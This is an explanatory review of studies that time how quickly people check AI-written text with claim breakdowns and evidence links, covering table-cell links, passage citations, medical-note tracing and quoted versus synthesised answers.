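# Do citations and claim-by-claim breakdowns save people time when they check AI-written text?

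## What a person does when checking a text, and what the aids change

Checking AI-written text means deciding whether each statement in it is right. Language models sometimes write false sentences, and these usually read just like true ones, so people who use such text in research, medicine or law have to check it themselves. Developers offer two aids. Claim splitting rewrites a passage as a list of atomic claims, each stating one fact that a reader can judge true or false on its own. An evidence link is a citation that takes the reader to a source, or to a passage, phrase or table cell within it. Researchers have timed people checking text with and without these aids, and have counted the errors they caught and missed.

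### The steps of a check

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) uses the sentence "Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede, has a diameter of 5,268 km" to illustrate an AI answer with citations. This short sentence states three facts: Ganymede is a moon of Jupiter, Jupiter has no larger moon, and Ganymede measures 5,268 km across.

A person checking the sentence reads it and makes sure its meaning is clear. They separate the three facts, since one can be wrong while the others are right. They find evidence for each, compare it with the claim, and decide whether to accept or reject the claim. In the example, two quotations accompany the answer, and neither covers the whole sentence alone. The one from a NASA page calls Ganymede the largest moon in the solar system, so the reader has to infer that it is also Jupiter's largest. The one from a Caltech page gives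 the diameter.

*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, lists nine stages in a professional fact-checker's work, from monitoring public debate to correcting a verdict after publication. Someone who checks an AI's answer mostly does the middle stages: putting a claim into checkable form, gathering evidence and judging it.

Comparing a sentence with its source requires a standard for what counts as support, and most of the research uses the one in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A source supports a sentence if an ordinary hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the statement "According to this source, ..." followed by the sentence. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and dates his first solo album, *Wonderwall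 Music*, to November 1968 supports the sentence "George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out", even though it does not state his age. The test cannot be applied to the bare answer "he was 25 years old" until someone adds who "he" is and which moment the answer refers to, a step called decontextualisation.

A sentence passes only if the source supports every part of it, so a changed detail or a missing piece of important context is enough to fail it. Rashkin and colleagues also hid the source while their annotators judged whether a sentence was clear, because people who can see the source tend to use it to fill in what a vague sentence leaves out. By design, the test does not check whether the source itself is right.

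### What each aid shortens, and what it adds

Claim splitting separates the claims in advance. The reader of the Ganymede sentence gets three lines instead of one and no longer has to notice that "largest" is a separate claim, but has more items to judge. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, had people split 500 Chinese answers by hand into 4,956 atomic claims, about ten per answer and two per factual sentence. There is also no obvious place to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits naturally into one claim per state but could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". The length of the list therefore depends on the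 tool as well as on the text.

Evidence links make it faster to find the evidence for a claim, but how much faster depends on where they point. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on AI text with evidence. Citations pointed to whole documents in 43% of the papers, paragraphs in 40%, single sentences in 12%, and individual words or word pieces in 2%. With most of these designs, the reader still has to search within the document or paragraph. Links also add work, because a sentence that combines several sources needs several links. In the answers that Worledge and colleagues collected, cited sentences had an average of 1.2 citations when the answer was mostly quotations, and 3.1 when a separate tool had added the citations afterwards.

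Developers wanted to spare readers this search before today's chatbots existed. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented GopherCite, a model that backed each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page or document so that people could judge the support faster than by reading the source. WebGPT, from the same period, also cited web sources, while Google's LaMDA showed only a web address.

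Both aids leave comparing and deciding to the person. Some tools also add an AI-written explanation of why a claim holds, which comes close to deciding for them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, connect this difference to older research on automation, in which machines mostly help people when they gather information but make people worse at noticing errors when they recommend decisions.

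### Certificates, and why prose has none

In computing, a certificate is information that makes an answer quick to check. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a filled grid in a few minutes by confirming that the printed digits are still in place and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The check does not depend on who filled in the grid or how.

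Programmers rely on the same asymmetry. When a solver reports that a logical formula has no solution, it has no filled grid to show, so it must output a proof, which a small trusted program checks step by step. *ProofSketcher* (2026) applies this method to mathematical reasoning by language models. The checking can be very reliable. In *Certify What You Plant* (2026), all 540 certificates for generated logic problems passed, and the checker caught every deliberate corruption that made a certificate invalid.

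Ordinary prose has no equivalent, because no finite set of rules settles whether one English passage supports another, the way checking 27 groups of digits settles whether a sudoku is solved. Kekatos and colleagues call the missing object a warrant, meaning a record, separate from the verdict, of what a system guarantees and on what grounds. Researchers have built something like it for narrow cases. Under *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a number counts as verified only if a program can match it to an entry in an authoritative dataset. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) describes a certificate that ties a scientific claim to declared evidence, but a person has to sign off on the step from the English sentence to its formal version. That step is a weak point in general, because if it changes the sentence's meaning, the proof may be valid but prove a different claim.

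A list of atomic claims, each with a link to evidence, is meant to let readers check a text without redoing the work behind it. It can fail because a source does not support the claim, a source is wrong, or the list leaves something out.

Cited pages often don't support the claims attached to them, and this is hard to spot without reading the pages. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on research questions. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific facts in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. An AI judge gave these scores and counted uncertain cases as failures, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep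 Research Agents* (2026) reports citation accuracy of 78% to 94% on another benchmark. It also reports a more basic fault, links to pages that never existed.

A claim without a supporting citation is not necessarily made up. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through AI-Q, an Nvidia system in which several AI agents search, take notes and write a cited report. Most errors in the finished reports arose in the agent that assembles the text. Only about 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its own inputs did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, where the agent had left out a citation, given too few, or relied on notes that had none. An AI judge classified the errors and agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sampled sentences. A reader who opens a link and finds no support for a claim has therefore learned that the citation is bad,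 but not that the claim is false.

A claim can also be supported by its source and still be false. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on questions that invite popular misconceptions. Raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The page was accurate, but the answer repeated the slogan as fact. A page that is itself wrong can also lead to a supported but false answer. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, therefore has separate verdicts for whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the claim holds given all the evidence.

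Omission is the hardest failure to notice, because nothing on the page marks the gap. If the list for the Ganymede sentence includes the moon's planet and diameter but leaves out the word "largest", a careful person would approve both items and never check the third fact. Splitting a sentence can also remove context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, from which a tool extracts "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker who finds evidence that Smith opposes regulation in health care may reject this claim, even though the original sentence was right. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found no criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. They also relay the objection that a sound statement can still mislead because readers infer more than it strictly says, a problem that better splitting would not remove.

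### Measuring speed and accuracy

Time to verify is the clock time a person takes to judge a claim, a sentence or a whole text. Worledge and colleagues time how long a person takes to judge whether the cited sources together support everything in one sentence. Citation coverage is the share of sentences that pass. Citation precision, a less strict measure, is the share of citations that support at least one claim in their sentence. If the Caltech link were removed from the Ganymede answer, the NASA link would still count as precise, but the sentence would no longer count as covered.

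A fast verdict is of little use if it is wrong, and a checker can err by accepting a wrong item or by rejecting a right one. The error detection rate is the share of wrong items that the checker marks as wrong. The false rejection rate is the share of right items marked as wrong. The acceptance rate is the share of all items marked as right. Accepting a wrong AI output is called overreliance.

Imagine ten claims, seven right and three wrong, and three people who check them.

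| Checker | Wrong claims rejected | Right claims rejected | Overall accuracy | Error detection rate | False rejection rate | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 of 3 | 2 of 7 | 80% | 100% | 29% | 50% |
| Ben | 2 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 80% | 67% | 14% | 70% |
| Carla | 1 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 80% | 33% | 0% | 90% |

All three have the same overall accuracy, yet Anna lets no error through and Carla lets through two of three. If *w* is the share of wrong items, *d* the error detection rate and *f* the false rejection rate, then

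accuracy = (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) + *wd*.

When *w*, the share of claims that are wrong, is small, *d* hardly affects the score. A person who accepts all ten claims without reading them scores 70% because three are wrong, and would score 95% on a text with one wrong claim in twenty.

The example uses the same proportions as Irons and colleagues, who made 30% of their answers wrong and so could treat 70% as the appropriate acceptance rate. Their groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, although one group missed far more of the wrong answers. An acceptance rate of 70% also does not prove that someone checked well, because a person who rejects three of the seven right claims and accepts all three wrong ones reaches the same rate with an accuracy of 40%.

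### Faster than what?

The studies measure time saved against three different baselines. In some, the comparison group sees the AI's text with no evidence. In others, it gets the whole source, as in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, where people had the full article as a searchable PDF. In others, it gets a coarser citation. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) compared links to short highlighted spans with links to entire documents. For answers to questions, the cited text behind each sentence averaged 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the short spans and about 2,150 with whole documents.

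These baselines leave the person with different amounts of searching to do, so savings measured against different baselines aren't directly comparable. Suppose, as an invented example, that comparing a claim with the right phrase takes 10 seconds, and finding the phrase takes another 30 seconds in a full article or 10 in a paragraph. A link straight to the phrase then saves 75% of the time compared with the article and 50% compared with the paragraph. If the person would otherwise have no evidence and guess from memory in 5 seconds, the link doubles the time. If they would otherwise search the web, it could save several minutes.

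The studies also measure time differently. Irons and colleagues averaged only the times for correct verdicts. Worledge and colleagues divided each person's times by that person's average time on answers made of quotations. This removes differences in reading speed, but the ratio compares one style of AI answer with another, so it cannot show how much time either style saves over reading the source.

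## Links to the exact table cell, phrase or passage

From 2023 on, several research groups built evidence links that lead straight to a table cell, a phrase or a few sentences, and timed people who used them. Most of them worked faster. In one experiment they also avoided far more errors, while in another they caught about as many as before. Very narrow links sometimes leave out part of the evidence.

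### Numbers linked to table cells

A reader can check the figures in an AI-written basketball summary against the match statistics, but finding the right cell takes time. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, presented SymGen, a method that links each figure to its cell. The language model receives the statistics as a list of named fields. To mention the visiting team's city, it writes the field's name, which a simple program then replaces with the stored value, such as "Portland". The reader sees ordinary prose with some words and numbers highlighted, and hovering over one shows the field it came from. The model can also write a small calculation, such as adding two quarter scores, and the result links to both numbers.

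Since the program copies the values, a linked number always matches its cell, but the model can still name the wrong field. Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 games and judged 99.8% of them right with GPT-3.5 and 99.5% with GPT-4. A cruder method, which looked for table values in the finished text and linked every match, was right only 35% to 46% of the time, because the same number can appear in many cells. If 0.5% of SymGen's references are wrong, a summary with 40 of them has at least one wrong reference about one time in six.

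For the timed experiment, the researchers recruited 60 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each person judged four summaries, two with links and two without. They always had the table of statistics and had to decide whether anything in the summary contradicted it. About half the summaries contained an error, which the researchers planted by swapping one reference for another whose value was within 2 of the original. Participants earned a reward for each right answer.

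Participants took an average of 1.98 minutes per summary with links and 2.50 minutes without, a saving of about 20%. They found the errors equally often either way, but each condition produced only about 60 verdicts on faulty summaries, so a difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. Participants also felt 5% more confident with links and rated the task 14% easier.

A link can make a planted error look correct. In one game from the paper's appendix, the Atlanta Hawks had 18 turnovers (times they lost the ball) and the Orlando Magic had 17. Swapping the references to these two numbers would produce the false sentence "The Hawks had 17 turnovers", with a link to the Magic's cell. A reader who hovers over the number finds a matching 17 in the table and has to read the label to learn that it belongs to the other team. A reader without links would look up the Hawks,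 find 18 and see the mismatch at once. The link therefore helps only people who read the label as well as the number. The participants had some warning of this, because one of their practice rounds included a link to the wrong field.

According to MIT EECS's article about the project, *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses*, a person may not notice that the model has cited the wrong field. In the same article, Shannon Shen, one of the two lead researchers, says the highlighting also helps by letting people concentrate on the unhighlighted words, which the program did not copy from the data.

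Those words need checking too. In the Hawks game, the quarter scores show that Atlanta trailed 42 to 45 at half-time. Yet in a sample summary in the appendix, written without references, GPT-4 wrote that the Hawks led from the first quarter to the end. No table cell contains this claim, so there is nothing to copy. The experiment did not test whether links help people find such errors, because the researchers planted errors only in linked numbers. Anyone who had concentrated on the unhighlighted text would have missed all the planted errors.

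### Sentences linked to short passages

Most AI-written text draws on documents, where a link has to lead to a passage. In Slobodkin and colleagues' method, "Attribute First, then Generate", the model chooses the passages before it writes. It copies relevant passages word for word from the sources, and a program locates each one by matching the text and drops any that it cannot find. The model then sorts the passages into groups, one for each planned sentence. It writes the sentences one at a time, with the earlier ones in view so that the text reads smoothly, and each sentence cites the group of passages it was written from. In the version that people tested, Google's Gemini model did the grouping and the writing in a single step.

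The comparison texts came from ALCE, a method in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. Readers had citations in both conditions, so the experiment measured only the benefit of narrower ones. Annotators from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged whether the cited text fully supported what the AI had written.

| Text | Citations lead to | Cited text per sentence | Time to verify | Sentences judged fully supported |
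|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Whole documents | 844 tokens | 47 seconds | 89.3% |
| Summaries | Short passages | 75 tokens | 22 seconds | 79.9% |
| Long answers | Whole documents | 2,153 tokens | 59 seconds | 87.6% |
| Long answers | Short passages | 48 tokens | 35 seconds | 94.4% |

Annotators saved more time on the summaries (53%) than on the long answers (41%), even though the cited text was shortened less for the summaries (11 times shorter) than for the long answers (45 times shorter).

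One reason is that the annotators can't have read the long citations in full. A passage of 2,153 tokens has about 1,600 English words, which take most people more than six minutes to read, but the annotators decided in 59 seconds. They must have skimmed or searched, so the narrow links saved them at most a minute of skimming. Reading 48 tokens takes around ten seconds. The annotators probably spent most of the remaining 35 seconds understanding the AI's sentence and comparing it with the passage, which a narrower link can't speed up. How much the sentence rewords its source also affects how long this takes.

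With short passages instead of whole documents, the support score fell from 89.3% to 79.9% for the summaries but rose for the long answers. The fall may be because a short passage is less likely than a whole document to contain every detail of a sentence. Separately, 27% of ALCE's sentences in the long answers had no citation in the automatic tests.

Slobodkin and colleagues examined 109 sentences that annotators had judged unsupported and found that about 42% were partly supported. The missing details were often in the same sentence as the highlighted passage or in the one next to it. A reader who sees the passage in the document can find them by reading the text around it. If a tool showed only the passage, a careful reader would reject some sentences that the document does support.

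The support scores came from the annotators' own verdicts, with no separate answer key, so the experiment measured how fast people decided but not how often they were right. Part of the fall in the summaries' scores could come from stricter checking, because someone who skims a long document may assume it contains a detail it lacks, while the gap is obvious in a two-line passage.

### Phrases linked to medical notes

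*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) studied patients reading doctors' notes, which are hard for non-experts to follow and which an AI summary can easily distort. The study had an answer key. Its tool shows the summary and the note side by side, and hovering over a phrase in either one highlights the corresponding passage in the other.

Here, GPT-4 first writes the summary, then splits it into small claims, and finally links each claim to a passage. Readers can spot a false claim if it has no highlighting, because the model found nothing to link it to, or if its link leads to a passage that contradicts it. In one example, GPT-4 wrote that the doctor requested more tests to monitor blood pressure, but the linked line describes the patient's high blood pressure as stable and continues the current treatment.

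The researchers recruited 21 people, mostly from a council of patients and family members, with a median age of 60. One did not finish, so the analysis covered 20. Each person answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors, then four about notes whose summaries doctors had checked. They had links for half the questions in each set. Every question had five options, and an answer counted as right only if the person ticked exactly the correct ones, so guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

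On the faulty summaries, participants answered 70% of the questions correctly with links (28 of 40) and 12.5% without (5 of 40). They took 1.8 minutes with links and 2.9 without. On the checked summaries, 90% of answers were correct with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both sets, the average time fell 44% with links, from 2.5 minutes to 1.4.

In the basketball experiment, by contrast, links saved time but did not change how many errors people found. Differences between the tasks may explain this. The basketball participants were looking for a contradiction between text and table, so they had to consult the table with or without links. The patients were answering questions about care, and anyone who took an answer from the summary would not have noticed that it conflicted with the note. The links probably affected whether patients compared the two texts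 at all, as well as how long the comparison took.

The researchers had also designed the questions so that anyone who trusted the summary was likely to get them wrong. Errors in the summaries were not that common. Doctors who reviewed 34 GPT-4 summaries of medical notes for the team found fabrications in three and unsupported extrapolations in three. The jump from 12.5% to 70% therefore shows how much links can help when an error affects the very thing a reader wants to know, not how much they would improve the average reader's understanding of an average summary.

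Without links, participants got 35 of 40 answers wrong on the faulty summaries, yet they were about as confident as they were with links. Their confidence would not have helped them judge when they needed to open the note.

Doctors had corrected the links in the second set of questions, so the links were better than an automatic tool can provide. Before correction, 129 of 159 links were completely right, 18 had small differences in meaning and 12 were wrong. One of the 18 linked "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", an inflammation of the nose and throat that often but not always causes both.

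The doctors took 10 to 25 minutes to check a summary and its links, for a typical summary of 150 words and a note of 300. Links saved patients about 1.1 minutes per question, so patients would have to ask 9 to 23 questions about the same note to save as much time as the doctors spent. Having experts make corrections may be worth the time for safety, but it does not save time overall when each note has one reader with a few questions.

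### Timed studies from 2026

The largest time saving comes from a system that summarises several news articles at once. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) reports that the system cut the time people needed to check a claim by a factor of 3.4, or about 71%, in a test with three annotators. The system splits each article into atomic claims and stores a word-for-word quotation with each one. It then merges claims that state the same fact, so that one sentence in the summary can link to matching passages in several articles. Because claims that state different facts can have similar wording, such as "30 killed" and "47 killed", a second model checks that each claim implies the other before they are merged.

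Every sentence in the finished summary links to a passage, because the program looks up the links in a stored table and deletes any sentence without a valid link. This guarantees only that the passage exists. The system can still misread an article, merge two different facts, or match a quotation to the wrong place when the same words occur twice.

Guan also tested the idea behind "Attribute First, then Generate", which is to choose the evidence before writing. In one version of the system, the model wrote the summary without citations and a program added them afterwards from the same pool of claims. Choosing the evidence first ensures that every sentence has a link, but the citations added afterwards were no less accurate.

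Legal reading tasks take much longer than checking a single claim. In *JudgmentLens* (2026), 16 people worked through complex court judgments, once with a plain PDF and once with a tool that adds structured overviews and links to the source. Their average time fell from 14.69 minutes with the PDF to 10.44 with the tool, a saving of 29%. With so few people, the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from one to almost eight minutes. Times also varied much less with the tool, which suggests that it helped slow readers most. Because the tool added both links and overviews, we can't tell how much of the saving came from the links. The links were also not always precise, and one participant complained that a link opened several passages, all of which had to be read again.

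Better links do not always save time. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) tested AI-generated links between a document's text and figures. People who had the links gave better answers but took about as long as people who did not. The researchers suggest that readers with links found the relevant details sooner, then spent the extra time double-checking other parts of the figures and text.

Something similar may have happened in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested two versions of an AI assistant with 26 creative professionals. Each participant edited scripts for 20 minutes with each version. Both versions had numbered citations that opened a source document. One also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red, depending on how well it matched the source, and clicking the underlined words opened the document at the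 exact passage.

Participants hovered over citations 21 times on average in this version, compared with 3.5 in the other. These averages exaggerate the change, because 95% of the hovers in this version were on the underlined quotations, which did nothing in the other. Opening a source is a better sign of checking, and it rose only from 1.8 to 2.6 times per person, which could be due to chance. Visits of less than 30 seconds rose more clearly, from 0.35 to 1.31 per person, so people seem to have used the exact links for quick looks. Participants had a fixed 20 minutes for each task, so the experiment could not show any time saved, and the colours make it hard to tell what the links alone contributed.

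### Links that are too narrow or lead to the wrong place

A link can save time only if it leads to the evidence a reader needs, and the right amount of evidence varies from claim to claim. *LAQuer* (2025) describes two problems with citations that a system sets in advance. If one citation covers a long stretch of AI text, a reader who doubts a single detail has to go through irrelevant passages. If it covers only a few words, the reader may have to look around the cited passage for the rest of the support. The paper proposes letting readers select any part of the AI text and ask for its source. The system then rewrites the selection as a fact that makes sense on its own and looks for passages that support it.

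*Attribution Gradients* (2025) keeps the citation fixed but lets the reader expand it in steps, from a short excerpt to the surrounding context. Participants' revisions to claims suggested that they had taken in more information with this tool than with ordinary citations. Both designs let readers start with a little text and ask for more, which would help with the partly supported sentences in Slobodkin and colleagues' experiment.

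Making citations narrower can also make them less accurate. Guan reports a 2026 finding by Wang and colleagues that models cite less well when they have to point to single sentences, because a statement often depends on several sentences.

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, propose a test for whether a cited passage is enough. Their example comes from journalists who extract the names of police officers from records of the use of force, in more than 3,500 cases and over 1.5 million pages. Suppose a model *L* reads a text *T*, answers a question *Q*, and cites a passage *P* from the text. The passage passes if the model gives the same answer when it reads only the passage:

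*L*(*P*, *Q*) = *L*(*T*, *Q*),

where answers with the same meaning count as equal. The passage is minimal if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer.

Models often cite sentences that aren't enough to reproduce their answers. When Lin and colleagues asked three models from 2024 to name the sentences behind their own answers, those sentences reproduced the answer in 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. Their program, BLIP, instead searches for a small passage that does reproduce the answer, at a cost comparable to that of answering the original question.

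If a model gives the same answer from a short passage as from the full document, the passage explains where the answer came from, but the answer may still be wrong. For example, a police report might name Officer Anderson on page 4 and correct the name to Officer Andrews on page 30. If the model overlooks the correction, it will answer "Anderson" from the full report and from page 4 alone. The minimal passage will then contain only page 4, and a reader who follows the link will find clear support for a false answer. Someone who read the whole report might find the correction.

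Newer models still cite the wrong place. *CiteVQA* (2026) tested 20 leading models on answering questions about scanned pages and marking the evidence on those pages. Every model gave some right answers without marking the right evidence. Most failures were links to the wrong page or the wrong element of a page, and few were slightly misplaced frames around the right element. The models did worst when the evidence was spread over several documents.

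How much time do such links cost? Suppose that checking a claim through a link takes *t* seconds, that checking it without a link takes *s* seconds, and that a share *p* of links are right. A reader who finds that a link is wrong has to start again without it, so the average time per claim is

*t* + (1 − *p*)*s*.

Suppose a reader tries the link first and checks without it only if the link is wrong. The average time per check is then *t* + (1 − *p*)*s*, where *t* is the time spent on the link, *s* is the time a check takes without one, and *p* is the share of links that are right. Links save time when *t* is less than *ps*. With invented times of 10 seconds for *t* and 40 seconds for *s*, the average is about 18 seconds if 81% of links are right, as in the uncorrected medical summaries. If only 53% are right, the average is about 29 seconds, which saves more than a quarter of the time.

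The calculation assumes that the reader notices every wrong link. This is easy when a link opens an unrelated page, but much harder when the linked cell holds the same number for the other team, or when the linked passage supports the claim and a correction appears 26 pages later. A wrong link that the reader misses adds no checking time, but the error stays in the text.

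## Quoted, paraphrased and synthesised answers

A link can take readers straight to the right passage, but they still have to compare the passage with the AI's sentence. This is quick when the sentence repeats the passage, and slower when the AI has reworded or shortened it or drawn a conclusion from it. In 2024, Worledge and colleagues at Stanford measured how much slower by giving people answers that drew on the same quotations but departed from them to different degrees. The further an answer departed from its sources, the more useful people found it and the longer they took to check each sentence.

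### Five kinds of answer

The researchers defined five kinds of answer by how each sentence, *u*, relates to the quotations it cites, *Q*. In the table, *Q* ⇒ *u* means anyone who accepts the quotations must also accept the sentence. *Q* ⇔ *u* means the reverse is also true, so the sentence and the quotations carry the same information.

| Kind of answer | What the AI does | Relation |
|---|---|---|
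| Extractive | Lists excerpts from the sources, like a page of search results | *u* is the quotation |
| Quoted | Joins short quotations, in quotation marks, with a few words of its own | *Q* ⇔ *u*, word for word |
| Paraphrased | Rewords the quotations without adding or dropping anything | *Q* ⇔ *u* |
| Entailed | Also drops details, combines facts and draws conclusions | *Q* ⇒ *u* |
| Abstractive | Also adds claims that no cited source supports | Only the cited claims follow from *Q* |

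One test question was whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, came from the same country. The quoted answer consists of four quotations: the first film is an Argentine film directed by Enrique Dawi, Dawi was an Argentine director, the second film was by Reg Traviss, and Traviss is British. The paraphrased answer gives the same facts in new words, and neither answer includes a yes or no. The entailed answer is one sentence, which answers no and explains that Dawi was Argentine and Traviss is British.

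Someone checking the quoted answer only has to make sure that no quotation is misleading out of context. The other two need closer reading. The paraphrased answer describes Dawi as a contributor to Argentine cinema, while the source describes him as an Argentine director. The question was about nationality, and a foreigner can contribute to Argentine cinema. The entailed answer gets his nationality right but cites only three of the four quotations, leaving out the one that states it. The quotation it cites for Dawi describes only the film as Argentine.

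Exact quotations can mislead too. When asked about the right to property in India, the AI quoted a statement that it is a legal right but not a fundamental one. The cited page contained those words, but they were one of the statements in a multiple-choice question that asked which were correct.

### How the researchers timed the checks

The 480 test questions came from four sets: real Google searches, searches prefixed with "Explain to a third-grader", questions that require combining several facts, and health questions from the public. For each question, GPT-4 made ten attempts at a quoted answer from source excerpts, and the researchers kept the one with the fewest words outside quotation marks. GPT-4 then rewrote this answer in three versions: paraphrased, entailed and abstractive. The evidence came before the text, as in "Attribute First, then Generate".

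Besides the five kinds of answer, the researchers tested two systems that worked differently, for a total of seven. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory and a Google tool called Vertex then searched for citations. The other was Google's Gemini chatbot, with citations from its "Double-check response" button.

Thirty-one workers from Mechanical Turk passed a screening test and received personal feedback before they started. They first rated each answer for fluency and usefulness, with the citations hidden. They then went through it sentence by sentence, with the cited excerpts alongside and the quotations highlighted. A timer measured how long they took to decide whether the citations fully supported each sentence. These times don't include the workers' first reading of the answer. No worker checked more than one kind of answer to the same question, because knowing the sources would have made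 later checks faster.

Worledge and colleagues report relative time to verify, where a value of 2 means that a sentence took a person twice as long as their average sentence from a quoted answer. They compared people with their own averages because different people checked different systems. In the first round, every annotator judged equal numbers of the five main kinds of answer. Only 14 annotators took part in the second round, a month later, which covered GPT-4 with Vertex and Gemini. Suppose Eva needs 20 seconds to check a quoted sentence and Tom needs 40, an average of 30, and only Eva returns for the second round, where she needs 50 seconds for a Gemini sentence. Using the group average would make Gemini seem to take 1.7 times as long as a quoted answer, when it took Eva 2.5 times as long.

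Annotators also get faster with practice, as Rashkin and colleagues had noticed in their own work. The second round therefore included quoted answers again, so the researchers could measure each person's current speed.

### Usefulness against checking time

Sentences from paraphrased answers took over 40% longer to check than sentences from quoted ones, and those from GPT-4 with Vertex took up to three times as long. Perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200% from the least to the most synthesised answers. Both trends appeared in all four sets of questions.

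The rise in usefulness is measured from raw excerpts, which averaged 236 words and often contained irrelevant material, while the extra time is measured from quoted answers. Replacing quotations with synthesis therefore does not triple an answer's usefulness. About three quarters of the quoted answers in the researchers' sample already had the top mark and could not improve. For the rest, the paraphrased version got the top mark 65% of the time and the entailed version 90%.

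The weaker quoted answers had different problems depending on the type of question. For health questions, 80% of them were too wordy. One answer about how often to test blood sugar used nine quotations, including several on how to prick a finger and use the meter. For questions that combined several facts, about half gave the facts without the conclusion. For the third-grader questions, 72% were in an unsuitable style. One explanation of church government, for example, used the words "bicameral" and "synodical".

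Paraphrasing can fix the style, but it doesn't shorten an answer or add a conclusion. On the health questions and those that combined facts, readers found paraphrased answers about as useful as quoted ones but took longer to check them. For such questions, a tool does better to either keep the quotations or write a full synthesis.

Worledge and colleagues recommend quotations where mistakes have serious consequences and the sources are already readable, as when a lawyer looks for passages in case files. Medical notes that a patient has to understand need rewriting, so checking them will take longer. The researchers also suggest quoting the most important points and synthesising the rest. The answer to the film question could be "No", followed by the quotations about the two directors. Readers would then have their conclusion and one easy inference to check.

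The usefulness ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because the annotators weren't asked to check facts when rating the answers. Synthesis also creates errors that a string of quotations can't contain. When Gemini was asked which of two films had the older director, it named the one whose director was born in 1956, then gave the other director's birth year as 1937. A reader could catch this mistake without opening a source.

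### Why synthesised answers take longer

Rewording may not be the only reason for the longer times, because answers with more synthesis also had more unsupported sentences and, in most cases, more citations per sentence. The table gives the figures for each system except the raw excerpts. Its last column, calculated from the researchers' counts, shows the share of all sentences that had a citation but lacked full support.

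| Answer | Words per answer | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences not fully supported | Cited but not fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 10% | 3% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 11% | 8% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 15% | 12% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 24% | 14% |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 34 | 3.14 | 57% | 18% |
| Gemini (2024) | 48 | 1.00 | 83% | 13% |

Annotators took longer over unsupported sentences, perhaps because they kept looking for evidence that wasn't there. But even among fully supported sentences, checking times rose as the answers became more synthesised.

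The number of citations explains only part of the increase. Paraphrased sentences had 12% more citations than quoted ones but took over 40% longer to check. Gemini's sentences had at most one citation each, yet took longer to check than any of the four kinds written from the quotations. Source length can't explain this, because Gemini's sources and the other excerpts were all about 1,000 characters long. Sentence length can't either, because Gemini's sentences averaged about 17 words and those in quoted answers about 20, by a rough calculation from the word and sentence counts.

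The result for GPT-4 with Vertex is harder to interpret because the quality of its citations changed along with its wording. In a sample of its faulty citations, about two thirds led to passages that shared keywords with the sentence but did not support it. For example, it cited a standards body's advice on punctuation for a claim about the purpose of plain English. People probably spent some of the threefold checking time reading and dismissing such passages. The comparison between quoted and paraphrased answers is easier to interpret because both used the same evidence and were about the same length.

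For the quoted answers, the annotators were told that they could trust every quotation to be word for word, because a program had matched the quotations to the sources. They only had to check the context, not the wording. Readers can save this time only if their tool does the same matching. If an AI might have altered a quotation, they have to compare it with the source as they would a paraphrase.

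The last column of the table shows a difficulty that checking times alone don't measure. In quoted answers, 68% of the sentences without full support had no citation at all, so a reader could spot them at a glance. In entailed answers, 67% of such sentences had citations that supported part of the sentence. To find the unsupported part, a reader has to read all the cited passages and notice what they leave out.

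The Gemini figures come from answers collected in August and September 2024, so they don't describe how well current systems cite. In those answers, 84% of Gemini's unsupported sentences had no citation.

### Checking a whole answer

A person who checks a whole answer may care more about the total time than the time per sentence. Synthesis has an advantage here because it makes answers shorter. Entailed answers had about 44% fewer sentences than quoted ones, so a whole entailed answer takes longer to check only if each of its sentences takes more than about 1.8 times as long as a quoted sentence.

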